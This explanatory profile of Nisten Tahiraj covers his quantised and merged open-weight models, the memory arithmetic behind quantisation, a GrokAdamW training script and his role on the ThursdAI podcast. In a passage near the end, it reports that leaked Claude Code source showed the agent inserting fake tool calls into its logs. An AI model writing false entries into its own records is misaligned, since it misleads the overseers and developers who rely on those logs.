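# Nisten Tahiraj: open-source AI developer and ThursdAI co-host

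## Who is Nisten Tahiraj, and what is on record about their earlier software work?

Nisten Tahiraj is a software developer who publishes language models small enough to run on ordinary computers, and a co-host of *ThursdAI*, a weekly show of AI news. Online they go by "nisten", a name that appears on the models' description pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, lists "Nisten" as a host of ThursdAI alongside Alex Volkov, who leads the show, and dates the first episode to 14 July 2023.

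Anyone searching for the name should expect odd spellings. When Volkov named his co-hosts on 14 May 2026, transcription software rendered Nisten Tahiraj as "Nistan Tahirih" in the text of ThursdAI's *I'm Back! + Agents get /goals, Meta gets Voice AI* (2026).

### Three lines of self-description

The only self-description found has three lines: Nisten Tahiraj; rakun.ai; Toronto, Canada. It appears under the heading "Author" at the bottom of the Hugging Face model card (the publisher's description page) for Biggie-SmoLlm, a very small model. The card is titled *TINY Frankenstein of SmolLM-135M upped to 0.18b*.

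The full card comes from a copy of the repository that another user, Niansuh, posted. A stored version of the card from Tahiraj's own repository, *EVEN SMALLER Frankenstein of smolLm-0.13b upped to 0.15b*, is much shorter and has no author lines. There is little reason to doubt the longer text, though, because its download links and training script point to nisten's own accounts, and several sentences match the short card word for word. In the longer text, Tahiraj also apologises for mislabelling the model's size, which is 0.18 billion weights rather than the 0.15 billion given in the short card. This suggests that Tahiraj revised the card.

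The card has no date, but it links to a post by Tahiraj on X. The number in an X post's address encodes when it was posted, in this case 3 August 2024. The three lines therefore describe Tahiraj at around that time and may no longer be accurate.

It is unclear what rakun.ai is or was. On the card it appears between the name and the city, where a company would normally go. It is also one of 18 organisations listed on nisten's Hugging Face profile, with no description. That list is weak evidence because membership does not necessarily mean a job. It includes Qwen, the group behind Alibaba's open models, but also ZeroGPU Explorers and Social Post Explorers, which are communities for trying out features of the site. No first-hand source turned up that describes rakun.ai's products, founding date, staff or Tahiraj's position there. It could be a company, a trading name for one person's work, or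 a project that never got far.

The profile doesn't help with the rest of the biography either. Tahiraj lists "boots & cats" under "AI & ML interests".

No account of Tahiraj's software work before 2023 turned up, nor did any mention of an employer, product or training from that period. This doesn't show whether they had an earlier career. The Biggie-SmoLlm card includes a complete training program in Python, so Tahiraj was clearly comfortable with that kind of code by 2024, but the program isn't evidence of where they worked before.

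The record of Tahiraj's earlier software work begins with a language model that someone else made and Tahiraj shrank. Understanding what that involved, and why people wanted it, requires knowing how a language model uses memory.

### Why memory decides who can run a model

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A relatively short program uses the weights to calculate the next token (a word or a piece of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the answers.

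"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source". Many publishers release a model's weights but not its training data or training code. Some also open up the data and the training, as Nvidia did when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights, in June 2026, according to ThursdAI's notes for that week.

A downloaded model costs nothing per question, works without an internet connection, and stays on the disk whatever its publisher later decides. That last advantage sounded a little theoretical until June 2026, when people's nationality began to determine which of the strongest closed models they could use. In the notes to that week's ThursdAI, *Fable Got Banned, Open Source Delivered*, the show's host asked listeners to imagine building a company on a model that a foreign government can switch off with one letter.

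So why doesn't everyone run their own? Mostly because of memory. For each new token, the program has to go through essentially all the weights, so they need to sit in fast working memory, either the computer's main memory or the memory on its graphics card. Take a model with 7 billion weights, a common size for home use. Publishers typically release weights at 16 bits each, and there are 8 bits to a byte:

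- at 16 bits: 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits = 14 GB
- at 4 bits: 7 billion × 4 = 28 billion bits = 3.5 GB

A laptop with 8 GB of memory cannot hold the 14 GB version, and one with 16 GB can barely hold it alongside the operating system. Either laptop can hold the 3.5 GB version. The program could read the 14 GB version's weights from disk instead, but at 3 GB a second, this would take almost five seconds per token.

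The smaller version is also faster, even where both fit. Suppose the laptop's memory delivers 50 GB a second. Reading 14 GB for every token caps the model at about 3.5 tokens a second, and reading 3.5 GB caps it at about 14. (Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which eases this limit. The machine still has to store all of them.)

The program needs some memory beyond the weights for a running record of the conversation, which grows with every token. To limit this, the commands nisten suggests on the Biggie-SmoLlm card cap the conversation at 1,024 tokens and store the record at 8 bits per number, half the usual 16.

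### How quantisation works

Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory, with some loss of quality. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. Rounding every weight in the model to one of the same 16 values would do a lot of damage, so the usual methods divide the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and give each block its own scale.

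If the weights in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7, a scale of 0.1 lets the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7 cover that range. A weight of 0.234 is stored in the file as 2. To use the weight, the program multiplies 2 by the scale and gets 0.2. The error is 0.034, and no weight in this block can be off by more than 0.05, half a step. If one weight in the block were 8.0 instead, the scale would have to be roughly ten times as coarse, and most of the other 31 weights would round to zero or one step away from it. Blocks are kept small so that an outlier reduces precision for only the few weights that share its block.

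The scales also take up space. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so this kind of "4-bit" storage uses 4.5 bits per weight, and the 7-billion-weight model takes about 3.9 GB rather than 3.5 GB. Average bits per weight is the fair way to compare two quantised files, since the number in a file's name tends to leave out this overhead.

The loss in quality depends on the model and on how heavily it is compressed. As a rule of thumb, an 8-bit version is very hard to tell from the original, a 4-bit version is slightly worse, and quality drops steeply below about 3 bits. Some weights also matter far more than others. One can run the original model on sample text, measure which weights affect the output most, and have the quantising program keep its rounding errors small for those weights. These measurements are called an importance matrix, and they help most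 at low bit counts.

All of this is still relevant as models have grown. The title of a July 2026 episode of ThursdAI mentions Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, and a 27-billion-weight model on a phone. By the same calculation as before, Inkling needs 1,950 GB at 16 bits and about 490 GB at 4 bits, far more than any laptop can hold. The 27-billion-weight model needs 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a phone only after heavy quantisation.

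### llama.cpp and GGUF

A quantised file needs a program that can read it, and home users have mostly used llama.cpp. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that its author, Georgi Gerganov, had already written whisper.cpp, which does the same job for a speech-to-text model. Gerganov's llama.cpp repository dates from 10 March 2023, according to GitHub's data. The project's summary is *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*. "Inference" means running a trained model, and "pure C/C++" means that the user does not need the large stack of Python software that AI researchers normally use.

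GGUF is the file format in which llama.cpp reads models. A single GGUF file holds the model's weights, in whatever number of bits the publisher chose, and the information the program needs to use them, such as the model's layout and list of tokens. Someone usually converts a newly released model to GGUF, quantises it to one or more sizes and uploads the results, and others download the size that fits their machine.

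A model can also be split between two kinds of memory. A language model is a stack of layers, and llama.cpp lets the user choose how many go to the graphics card, leaving the rest to the ordinary processor. Tahiraj has published commands for both extremes. The command for Biggie-SmoLlm sends no layers to the graphics card and uses a single processor core. The one for an earlier model, Obsidian, specifies 42 layers, more than a model of that size has, so that everything goes to the card.

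### The first release on record

Tahiraj's earliest public work on record with open-weight models also involved Obsidian. Nous Research, which develops open models, had made Obsidian-3B, a model with roughly 3 billion weights that accepts both images and text. The card for the shrunken version credits the original to Nous Research and describes the file as a "gguf q6 quantised version by Nisten", so Tahiraj's part was the conversion. Quantising a model involves no new training, unlike fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

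The file sizes in nisten's *obsidian-3b-multimodal-q6-gguf* can be used to check the arithmetic above. The 16-bit version is 5.59 GB and the quantised version is 2.3 GB, about 41% as much. Since 41% of 16 is about 6.6, the "q6" file uses about 6.6 bits per weight, with six for the weight itself and the rest mostly for scales. The part of the model that handles images is a separate 601 MB file, which Tahiraj left at 16 bits. Using the model with images therefore required about 2.9 GB for the two files, compared with 6.2 GB without quantisation. A machine with 8 GB of memory could run the quantised model comfortably but could not practically run the 16-bit one.

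Tahiraj also uploaded the 16-bit GGUF file, with a note saying it was "for use for quantizing to any other version". Anyone who wanted a smaller or more exact copy could make one from this file without repeating the conversion. Tahiraj later added a settings file for LM Studio, a desktop application for people who prefer not to type commands.

Most of the card is instructions for running Obsidian. Users had to download a modified copy of llama.cpp from another developer's "stablelm-support" branch, presumably because the main program could not yet load a model with Obsidian's design. Tahiraj combined the download, build and launch into one block of text to paste into a terminal on a Mac or Linux machine. After that, starting the model takes a single line ("that's it, it's literally one command"), and the user talks to it through a browser page served by their own computer.

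Hugging Face shows the age of these files only in the form "7 months ago", and the discussion page of nisten's repository is no more exact. Together the pages suggest a release in late 2023. It can't be much earlier, since llama.cpp adopted the GGUF format only in August 2023.

No post or interview turned up in which Tahiraj explains what drew them to this work. The response to Obsidian was friendly but modest, with just under 70 likes on the later of two stored copies of the page. Two users had opened discussions there, one about the conversion and one about an error on Windows, a system the paste-in instructions did not cover.

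## What has Tahiraj built and released?

Nearly everything Tahiraj has published starts from a model that someone else trained. Tahiraj's own contribution varies by release, from converting a file to rebuilding and partly retraining the network.

### Obsidian-3B

In late 2023, Tahiraj packaged Obsidian-3B, an image-reading model from Nous Research, with a smaller language file and a one-line command to start it. Tahiraj left the 601 MB image component at 16 bits, which was sensible because shrinking it as much as the language file would have saved only about 350 MB more and risked worse answers about every image.

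A stored copy of Tahiraj's model card shows 1,461 downloads in the previous month. That is a fair number for a model that needed a modified llama.cpp, though Hugging Face's counts include automated downloads.

### Llama 3.1 405B on one Mac

Tahiraj's next big job involved a model more than a hundred times larger, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, according to OpenRouter's catalogue entry for the model, *Meta* (2024). The model's 405 billion weights need about 810 GB at 16 bits each.

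Tahiraj made a version of the base model (the one without training as an assistant) for Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip with up to 192 GB of memory. The chip's processor and graphics cores share that memory, whereas the graphics card in most computers has its own, much smaller memory. *Local Models Within Reach* describes Apple's design as well suited to running language models. To fit in 192 GB, the model's 405 billion weights can average at most 3.8 bits each.

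The four files in nisten's *meta-405b-base-gguf* total 192.1 GB, or 3.8 bits per weight. They fit tightly in the Mac's 192 GB of memory because memory makers use a slightly larger gigabyte than file listings do. In the file listing's units, the Mac has about 206 GB, which leaves 14 GB for the operating system and the conversation.

Tahiraj called this version "q3q8". The card gives no recipe, but the name suggests a mix of 3-bit and 8-bit weights. In llama.cpp, the 3-bit formats use about 3.1 to 3.4 bits per weight and the 8-bit format uses 8.5, so an average of 3.8 would allow roughly a tenth of the weights to be stored at 8 bits.

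Tahiraj described the same technique more fully for another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has 236 billion weights. According to nisten's *Custom quantizations of deepseek-coder-v2-instruct optimized for cpu inference*, Tahiraj's version combines 4-bit and 8-bit weights because newer server processors have fast instructions for 8-bit arithmetic. Making it required custom code, but standard llama.cpp can run it. Tahiraj reports 17 tokens a second on 64 Arm cores. That speed is partly due to DeepSeek's design, which uses only about 21 billion of the weights for each token.

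The 405B repository is also tagged "imatrix", for importance matrix. Each weight multiplies an input, so a rounding error in the weight matters in proportion to the size of that input. If rounding leaves a weight off by 0.04, the product is off by 0.4 when the input is usually around 10, but by a negligible 0.004 when the input is usually around 0.1.

To build the matrix, one runs the model on sample text and records the average squared size of each input. Call this *a*. When the quantising program picks the scale *s* for a block of weights, it then tries to make this sum as small as possible:

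Σ *a*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *s*·*q*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is an original weight and *q*ᵢ is the whole number that the program stores in its place. Weights with large inputs dominate the sum, so the program picks a scale that keeps their errors small and allows larger errors in the others. This doesn't make the file bigger. But the measurements depend on the sample text, so they may be a poor guide for, say, a language that the sample left out.

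nisten's *Custom quantizations of the base Meta-Llama-3.1-405B* includes some measurements of how much quality q3q8 lost, given as perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 1. The last column below converts the scores back into probabilities.

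| Version of the base model | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.22 | 82% |
| q3q8 | 1.38 | 72% |
| 2-bit | 3.16 | 32% |

q3q8 is noticeably worse than the 8-bit version, which would need about 430 GB, but far better than the 2-bit one. The base model has no 16-bit run for comparison, but the 8-bit version is probably a good stand-in, since Tahiraj got 1.2693 at 16 bits and 1.2698 at 8 bits on Hermes 405B, a fine-tuned relative. These figures are rough, drawn from only 12 passages of unnamed text and listed under a heading that labels them a work in progress and "just a dump", but the gap between q3q8 and the 2-bit version is much too large for that to matter.

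Tahiraj also converted the instruct model (the version that Meta trained to follow instructions) and uploaded both the 16-bit file and the importance matrix. Another publisher used them to make smaller versions. *Llama 3.1 405B Quants and llama.cpp versions that is used for quantization* lists versions from 157.7 GB down to 86.8 GB (1.7 bits per weight) and links to Tahiraj's repository for both files. Tahiraj's uploads saved the publisher from having to handle two copies of an 810 GB model for the conversion and run the model to produce the importance matrix.

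Tahiraj wasn't the only one doing this. *Meta Llama 3.1 405B i1 GGUF* also offers importance-matrix versions of the base model, including an 86.9 GB file labelled "for the desperate". Meta trained the model and llama.cpp's developers wrote the quantisation methods. Tahiraj chose which parts of the model got more bits and did a lot of heavy file processing that others could then skip.

### Biggie-SmoLlm

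Six days after Meta's release, Tahiraj published a model about 3,000 times smaller, nisten's *Biggie-SmoLlm-0.15B-Base* (2024). Its commit history dates the first upload to 29 July 2024. Tahiraj started with SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million weights that Hugging Face's researchers had trained. According to a comparison table in *L20 Edu 135M*, they trained it on 600 billion tokens using 64 Nvidia H100 processors. Tahiraj then made the model larger by merging, without any training.

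An earlier project shows more clearly what merging involves. In January 2024 Tahiraj was building large models out of Code Llama, Meta's programming model; the commits for nisten's *BigCodeLlama-169b* fall on the 29th and 30th of that month. *BigCodeLLama 92b LFG* gives the complete recipe for a smaller one:

- take the first 69 layers of the instruction-following Code Llama 70B
- stack on top of them layers 42 to 79 of the version specialised in Python (counting from 0)

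Each original model has 80 layers and about 70 billion weights, while the merged model has 107 layers and 92 billion weights. Where the two join, the output of the first model's layer 68 goes into the second model's layer 42, though no one trained them to work together. The merged model can still produce coherent text because each layer makes a fairly small adjustment to a shared list of numbers, so repeating some of the processing does limited harm. The extra layers may not improve the model, and Tahiraj presented it as an experiment "to see how it benchmarks".

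There is no such recipe for Biggie-SmoLlm. Tahiraj writes of "semi-automated continuous merging to figure out the recipe" in the full card, *TINY Frankenstein of SmolLM-135M*, which is also in his own repository, and links to Sakana AI's code for evolutionary merging. In that method, a program generates many candidate merges, tests them, and builds the next round from the best. It is unclear how closely Tahiraj followed it. A larger related model, which went from 0.36 to 0.4 billion weights, took about five hours of continuous merging, according to the original card reproduced in QuantFactory's *Biggie-SmoLlm-0.4B-GGUF*.

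The file sizes reveal part of the missing recipe, but they also cast doubt on Tahiraj's later correction of the model's size to 181 million weights. The "0.15B" stayed in the name because other people's training scripts already depended on it. A further-trained copy in Syed-Hasan-8503's *SmoLlm-0.15B-GrokAdamW* is 304 MB, which is 152 million weights at 16 bits per weight.

The difference is almost exactly the size of one word table. SmolLM's table has 576 numbers for each of 49,152 tokens, 28.3 million in all. The model uses it both to turn each incoming token into numbers and to score the candidates for the next one. The early conversion to GGUF seems to have written the table out twice. nisten noticed a problem at the time and uploaded the 8-bit file with the note "caution weird file increases with llama.cpp". Counting the table once gives 152 million weights, so the original name was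 about right.

By the same arithmetic, Biggie-SmoLlm has 35 layers, five more than SmolLM-135M, since each layer has about 3.5 million weights and Biggie-SmoLlm has 17.7 million extra. But the PyTorch file in nisten's repository is only 269 MB, the same size as the 30-layer original. PyTorch saves weights only once if several layers share them, so the five added layers were most likely exact copies of existing ones. They gave the model no new knowledge, only more weights for later training to adjust.

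### How the GrokAdamW script works

Tahiraj's card includes a program for that training. It fine-tunes the model on Capybara, a collection of conversations, for up to 3,000 steps of 16 conversations each. At a maximum of 2,048 tokens per conversation, this comes to less than 100 million tokens, under 0.02% of what SmolLM had already been trained on. Tahiraj estimates that the job needs about 14 GB of graphics memory, which a single good gaming GPU can provide.

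The unusual part is the optimiser, the piece of the program that decides how to change the weights. At each step the program measures the loss (how badly the model predicted the training text) and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each weight's effect on the loss. The standard optimiser, AdamW, smooths these gradients over time and adjusts the step size for each weight. Eric Hartford, in *GrokAdamW*, added another stage in front of this, and Tahiraj's script contains a version of it. For a weight with gradient *g*:

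1. Limit *g* to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Calculate a decay rate, α = 0.98 · exp(−0.1 · *S*), where *S* is a signal of how training is going.
3. Update a running average of past gradients: *m* ← α·*m* + (1 − α)·*g*.
4. Add twice that average back to the current gradient: *g*′ = *g* + 2*m*.
5. Give *g*′ to AdamW in place of *g*.

In Tahiraj's script, the signal *S* comes from the training loss. The script combines two batches for each step and halves each batch's loss before storing it as the signal. A loss of 3 therefore gives a signal of 1.5 and a decay rate of about 0.84, compared with about 0.73 for a signal of 3. At 0.84, the average covers about the last six steps. As the loss falls towards zero, the decay rate rises towards 0.98 and the average covers about the last 50 steps.

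If the gradient for a weight is the same at every step, the average *m* settles at *g*, and *g*′ is three times *g*. If the gradient flips between plus and minus instead, *m* stays close to zero, and *g*′ is only about 1.2 times *g*. AdamW then divides out the overall size, so the weight doesn't move three times as fast, but steady gradients count for more relative to step-to-step noise. GrokAdamW also needs more memory, because it stores three extra numbers for every weight and AdamW stores two. The optimiser file that Syed-Hasan-8503 saved is 914 MB, three times the size of the model, as expected, and it refers to a function with the same name as one in Tahiraj's script.

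Hartford built the optimiser to bring on grokking sooner. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts getting unseen ones right. Some research links this late improvement to the slow-changing part of the gradient, which the optimiser amplifies. The evidence comes mainly from toy problems. Even *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), a later comparison of two other optimisers, used seven numerical tasks, most of them modular arithmetic. Such tasks are very different from training for three passes over a set of chat transcripts.

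Tahiraj's script also departs from Hartford's description by using training loss alone as its signal, which doesn't show whether a model is memorising or learning. Hartford's example signal is the gap between the loss on held-out text and the loss on training text, which grows when a model is memorising. The script also omits a correction in Hartford's formulas that keeps AdamW's early steps from being too large, although a gradual warm-up over the first 30 steps partly compensates.

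A worse problem is that the script tests the model on its own training data, using the first 1,000 conversations every 300 steps. At the end it keeps the saved version that did best on them, so a model that had simply memorised those conversations would score best. Holding them out of training would have taken a line or two of code. Without that, the script can't detect grokking, which is by definition an improvement on examples the model hasn't trained on. The card also doesn't compare the results with plain AdamW.

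It is unclear whether GrokAdamW produced the trained file that people download. Hartford writes that it "was used to train" the model, and the file's name includes "groked". But in a note with the upload, nisten credited an "unreleased gandam2 optimizer", which could be a variant of GrokAdamW or something else. The card also lists "BitNet Integration", but nothing in the script restricts weights to three values, as BitNet does.

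### Can it really do 160 tokens a second?

Tahiraj says the trained model, a 164 MB file, produces 160 tokens a second on one processor core. The program reads essentially the whole file once per token, so that speed requires reading about 26 GB from memory a second (164 MB × 160). A single core in a recent desktop or laptop can do that, but many server cores can't because each gets a smaller share of the machine's memory speed. The calculations come to about 49 billion operations a second, which is also feasible for a modern core that handles dozens of 8-bit numbers at once.

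The claim is therefore plausible on good hardware, though the card's text doesn't name the processor. The first of the card's two commands is the right one for repeating the test. The second is under a heading that includes "only one CPU core", but it lacks the setting that limits llama.cpp to one core, so the program will normally use several.

The card gives no benchmark scores, and speed doesn't measure quality. The original SmolLM-135M answers about 4% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and copying five layers won't have added any facts. Tahiraj says that before fine-tuning, the merged model was coherent for the first 100 tokens, which is a little over half a second of output at 160 tokens a second. He also warns that the settings for the trained version are "very finicky".

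Small models also have less room for compression. The upload notes in nisten's *Biggie-SmoLlm-0.4B* describe the trained sibling as "crazy 5bit coherent", but the note on the 4-bit file reads "ok here it starts to get dumb". Although labelled 4-bit, that file is 307 MB, or about 6 bits per weight.

Tahiraj offered Biggie-SmoLlm, with working code, as a base for other people to train, and at least one other person seems to have used it that way, so none of this makes it a failure. The release is good evidence that Tahiraj can take a model apart and reassemble it, but it doesn't show that the merging or the optimiser made the model better.

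### Since 2024

A brief search turned up no model that Tahiraj released in 2025 or 2026. One may well exist, since small uploads to Hugging Face are easy to miss.

Running a model like the 405B locally has become much more practical since Tahiraj attempted it. Besides fitting in a Mac's memory, the model had to run fast enough. The M2 Ultra's memory delivers at most 800 GB a second, and q3q8 has to read 192 GB for every token, which limits it to about four tokens a second. In the panel discussion *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), Alex Cheema of EXO Labs recalled getting two tokens a second from Llama 405B on local hardware, which was too slow to be useful.

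Mixture-of-experts models changed this by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. One version in ubergarm's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-GGUF* takes 180 GiB at 3.9 bits per weight, almost the same size as Tahiraj's q3q8. But it uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion weights per token, which means reading about 8 GB instead of 192 GB. This raises the upper limit on the same Mac from four tokens a second to more than 90.

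Mixed precision has caught on too. *deepseek v4 gguf* offers DeepSeek V4 Flash in 80.8 GiB for Macs with 128 GB of memory, storing the experts at about 2 bits and most other weights at 8.

Old and small machines have also become better at running AI models. *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need*, by point.free, describes running Gemma 4, with about 25 billion weights, at reading speed on a 2016 server processor with no graphics card. This took 25 command-line settings and a modified llama.cpp. One panellist recalled that in about 2023 a model on a phone took 20 minutes to finish a sentence. Another now considers a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on an iPhone equal to GPT-4o, though without a test to support this. Cheema reported running the 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra at 30 tokens a second on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines.

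The largest open-weight models are still too big for any of this. One of the most heavily compressed versions in *Kimi K3 GGUF* takes 553 GiB, nearly three times the memory of the Mac Tahiraj was targeting.

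## Who has Tahiraj worked with, and what is their public role now?

Tahiraj belongs to a loose circle of developers who use one another's models, data and code. Several of them also discuss AI news on the same weekly show. There is much less evidence that Tahiraj has built anything jointly with any of them.

### LDJ, Nous Research and Cognitive Computations

LDJ (Luigi D.) is named most often alongside Tahiraj. In *obsidian-3b-v0.5*, tomasmcm reproduces Nous Research's description of Obsidian, the image-reading model that Tahiraj shrank in 2023. According to that description, LDJ and Quan N. led the project, and Nous Research developed the model with Virtual Interactive. LDJ also supplied the Capybara dataset, and Quan N. supplied the training procedure. The description doesn't mention Tahiraj, whose conversion needed only the published files.

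Capybara appeared again the following summer, in the training script on nisten's card for Biggie-SmoLlm. The script downloads the dataset from LDJ's account, which didn't require any cooperation either because the dataset is public.

Tahiraj and LDJ probably knew each other by the time of the Obsidian conversion, though. LDJ was discussing a new model on ThursdAI at the start of August 2023, three weeks after Tahiraj introduced themselves there. By January 2026 the two were covering a topic together on air. The show is their only clear collaboration.

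Tahiraj's link with Cognitive Computations, Eric Hartford's group, is a little stronger. Tahiraj kept a separate copy of the group's GrokAdamW optimiser on GitHub, with a training script for Biggie-SmoLlm, and credited the group with "laying the groundwork". Hartford named Biggie-SmoLlm as a model trained with the optimiser. These mutual credits suggest that the two were in touch, or at least followed each other's work closely. But no joint announcement or shared commit history turned up, so this may be another case of one developer adapting another's published work.

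### The groups on Tahiraj's profile

Besides Qwen, the organisations on nisten's Hugging Face profile include SkunkworksAI and HydraLM, two groups working on open models, as well as the Unofficial Mistral Community, open/acc and On Device Medical Notes.

An organisation on Hugging Face is a shared account. Its administrators decide who joins and whether a member may upload files or only read them, and the public list doesn't show which access a member has. Qwen is among the entries, but nothing found suggests that Tahiraj worked on Alibaba's models. A commit under nisten's name in a group's repository or a credit on one of its model cards would be better evidence, but neither turned up for any of these groups.

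The most intriguing of them is On Device Medical Notes, whose name suggests software that writes medical notes without sending data to a server. A small local model would suit that job because patients' details would never leave the device. Tahiraj also belongs to a group called "drllama" and upvoted an article about open-source health tracking with wearables. These hint at an interest in medicine but don't show that Tahiraj built a medical product.

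The profile also adds to the sparse record of Tahiraj's models after 2024. Tahiraj had liked Qwen's QwQ-32B five days before the stored copy was made, and had updated their own model, q3-reasoner-gguf, about a month before it. ThursdAI covered QwQ's release on 6 March 2025, so the update can't be much older than early February 2025. The update could have been a new model or a change to an old one.

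### How ThursdAI works

Alex Volkov started ThursdAI as a live audio conversation on Twitter, and by his account the group met every week from the day GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That July he began publishing the conversations as a podcast. He was then running a start-up, Targum.video, and offering AI consulting. By March 2024, according to MLOps Community's *Becoming an AI Evangelist* (2024), he was an AI evangelist at Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers.

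Weights & Biases, which now presents the show, is owned by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Volkov sometimes directs readers of his notes to CoreWeave's service to try a model the panel has just discussed, so listeners have reason to keep CoreWeave's commercial interest in mind. No source was found on whether Tahiraj is paid to appear.

A typical episode lasts about an hour and a half. Volkov goes through the week's releases, guests from AI companies explain their products, and the panel argues about them or tries them live. ThursdAI's *DeepSeek V3.2 Goes Gold Medal, Mistral Returns to Apache 2.0* (2025) opened with each co-host's pick of the week. Wolfram Ravenwolf, who runs his own benchmark for AI agents, chose Mistral's return to a permissive licence, while Yam Peleg wanted to talk about Claude Opus.

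The panel changes from week to week. Pod Engine's page for ThursdAI also lists LDJ, Peleg, Ravenwolf and Peter Gostev as hosts, but it isn't a formal roster. It lists LDJ under three spellings, which suggests that software compiled it, and Volkov treats Gostev as a guest from the model-ranking site Arena in his notes. The page omits Ryan Carson, whom Volkov called a co-host in January 2026. Peleg and Carson ran the live show when Volkov took a week off in May.

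### Tahiraj's part in the show

Tahiraj was on the podcast from its first episode, recorded on 13 July 2023. In the transcript on ThursdAI's Play Podcasts page, they speak second, after Volkov, and the transcription software misspells their name as "NISten Tahira". Their introduction begins "I worked on, well, released", so they had evidently released something months before Obsidian.

Volkov also mentions a debate the previous day, 12 July 2023, with Nisten, someone called Roy and others. This is Tahiraj's earliest dated public appearance, though Tahiraj may well have joined the live conversations earlier, since they had been running for four months.

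On 8 January 2026, Tahiraj and LDJ helped cover Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next platform for AI computing, on air. In ThursdAI's *Vera Rubin's 5x Jump, Ralph Wiggum Goes Viral, GPT Health Launches* (2026), Volkov summed up the platform as a four- to fivefold improvement, but he didn't record what Tahiraj and LDJ each explained.

The 2 April episode covered a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to the notes on Play Podcasts, the code showed that the program adds fake tool calls (requests to run a command or open a file) to its logs. Some developers train their own models on these logs, and a model trained on fake calls may learn to make requests unrelated to the task. Volkov told readers to stop training on the raw logs and either pass them through a model such as Qwen or filter out the noise, and he credited the advice as "a Nisten tip".

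The advice is sensible, but a filter that checks only the log could easily miss a convincing fake. If there is a record of the commands the computer actually ran, comparing the log with that record would be safer.

#### The Olympus Mons test

Tahiraj's most regular contribution is a test about Mars. Volkov describes it in different weeks as an escape-velocity test and as a "Martian railgun from Olympus Mons". The exact prompt was not found, but the task seems to be to design and simulate a launcher on Mars's tallest volcano that can send a load off the planet. Tahiraj was already fond of such prompts in 2024, when the sample command for Biggie-SmoLlm included someone asking NASA about taking a cat to Mars.

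The problem has a core that anyone can check. The speed needed to escape is √(2*GM*/*r*), where *GM* is the strength of Mars's gravity (4.28 × 10¹³ m³/s²) and *r* is the distance from the planet's centre to the summit, about 3,411 km. The answer is about 5 km a second. A launcher with steady acceleration *a* must then be *v*²/2*a* long:

- at 100 times Earth's gravity, for sturdy cargo: about 13 km
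- at 3 times Earth's gravity, for passengers: about 430 km

A model that puts people on a 13 km track has made a serious mistake, however good the animation looks.

The results have become more elaborate over 2026. In April, Volkov reported in ThursdAI's notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had given him and Tahiraj very detailed 3D scenes. In May, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept correcting and overcorrecting itself until it had built something like a game. Logan Kilpatrick of Google, a guest on that episode, said with a laugh that the model was very determined, possibly because Google had overreacted to complaints that Gemini was lazy.

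Anthropic's Fable 5 went further on 11 June. According to the episode notes collected with *Fable Got Banned, Open Source Delivered*, it built the whole solar system, a space train with little people in it, and a cost estimate detailed enough to include solar panels and the use of local iron. Tahiraj considered it completely different in level from anything else.

That is a fair reaction to a demonstration but weak evidence about the physics. Volkov's notes describe how much each model built, but don't record whether anyone checked the speed or the length of the track. They also don't mention repeated runs, so some of the difference between two models could be luck. Ravenwolf's benchmark is better suited to ranking models because it runs the same tasks several times and shows how much the scores vary. Tahiraj's test is quicker, and anyone watching can see what a new model attempts that the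 last one didn't.

#### An objection about speed

Tahiraj isn't always impressed by the models the panel discusses. On 14 May they covered a preview from Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, of a model that listens, watches and talks at the same time. It has 276 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Tahiraj said 1.2 seconds is not exactly fast for a model like that on a rack of B300s, Nvidia's data-centre chips.

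The memory arithmetic supports this. At 8 bits per weight, the chip has to read about 12 GB for each token. One B300 can read about 8,000 GB a second, so each read takes about 1.5 milliseconds, and hundreds would fit in 1.2 seconds. Most of the 1.2-second delay must come from something other than reading the weights for the first word.

The best reply is that judging the model by speed alone overlooks what is new about it. In ThursdAI's notes, Volkov called Tahiraj's point fair but was more interested in the model's sense of time and its ability to comment unprompted on what it sees, for example by counting someone's push-ups. The same notes give a delay of 0.40 seconds for taking turns in conversation, compared with more than a second for competitors. The two delays presumably measure different things.

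#### A possible security tool

The same episode provides a lead on more recent programming work. StationLM, which publishes automatically generated podcast summaries, credits "Nistan Tahirih" with creating a scanner for malware connected with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Its summary also describes Tahiraj discussing security and sandboxing (running a program where it can't reach the rest of the computer).

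The summary alone is weak evidence, and no repository or post by Tahiraj turned up to confirm that the scanner exists or show what it checks. It would fit with Tahiraj's habit of publishing scripts for other people to run.

### What has Tahiraj said about open models and regulation?

Searches found no post, interview or essay in which Tahiraj sets out a position on open-weight models, local AI or regulation. The closest is a remark from 18 June 2026, known only from Volkov's paraphrase.

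The US government had just ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had responded by withdrawing both models completely. Volkov wrote in *Fable Got Banned, Open Source Delivered* that Europeans had spent years lecturing everyone about AI restrictions and now had restrictions imposed on them, an obvious irony that Nisten "enjoyed a little too much".

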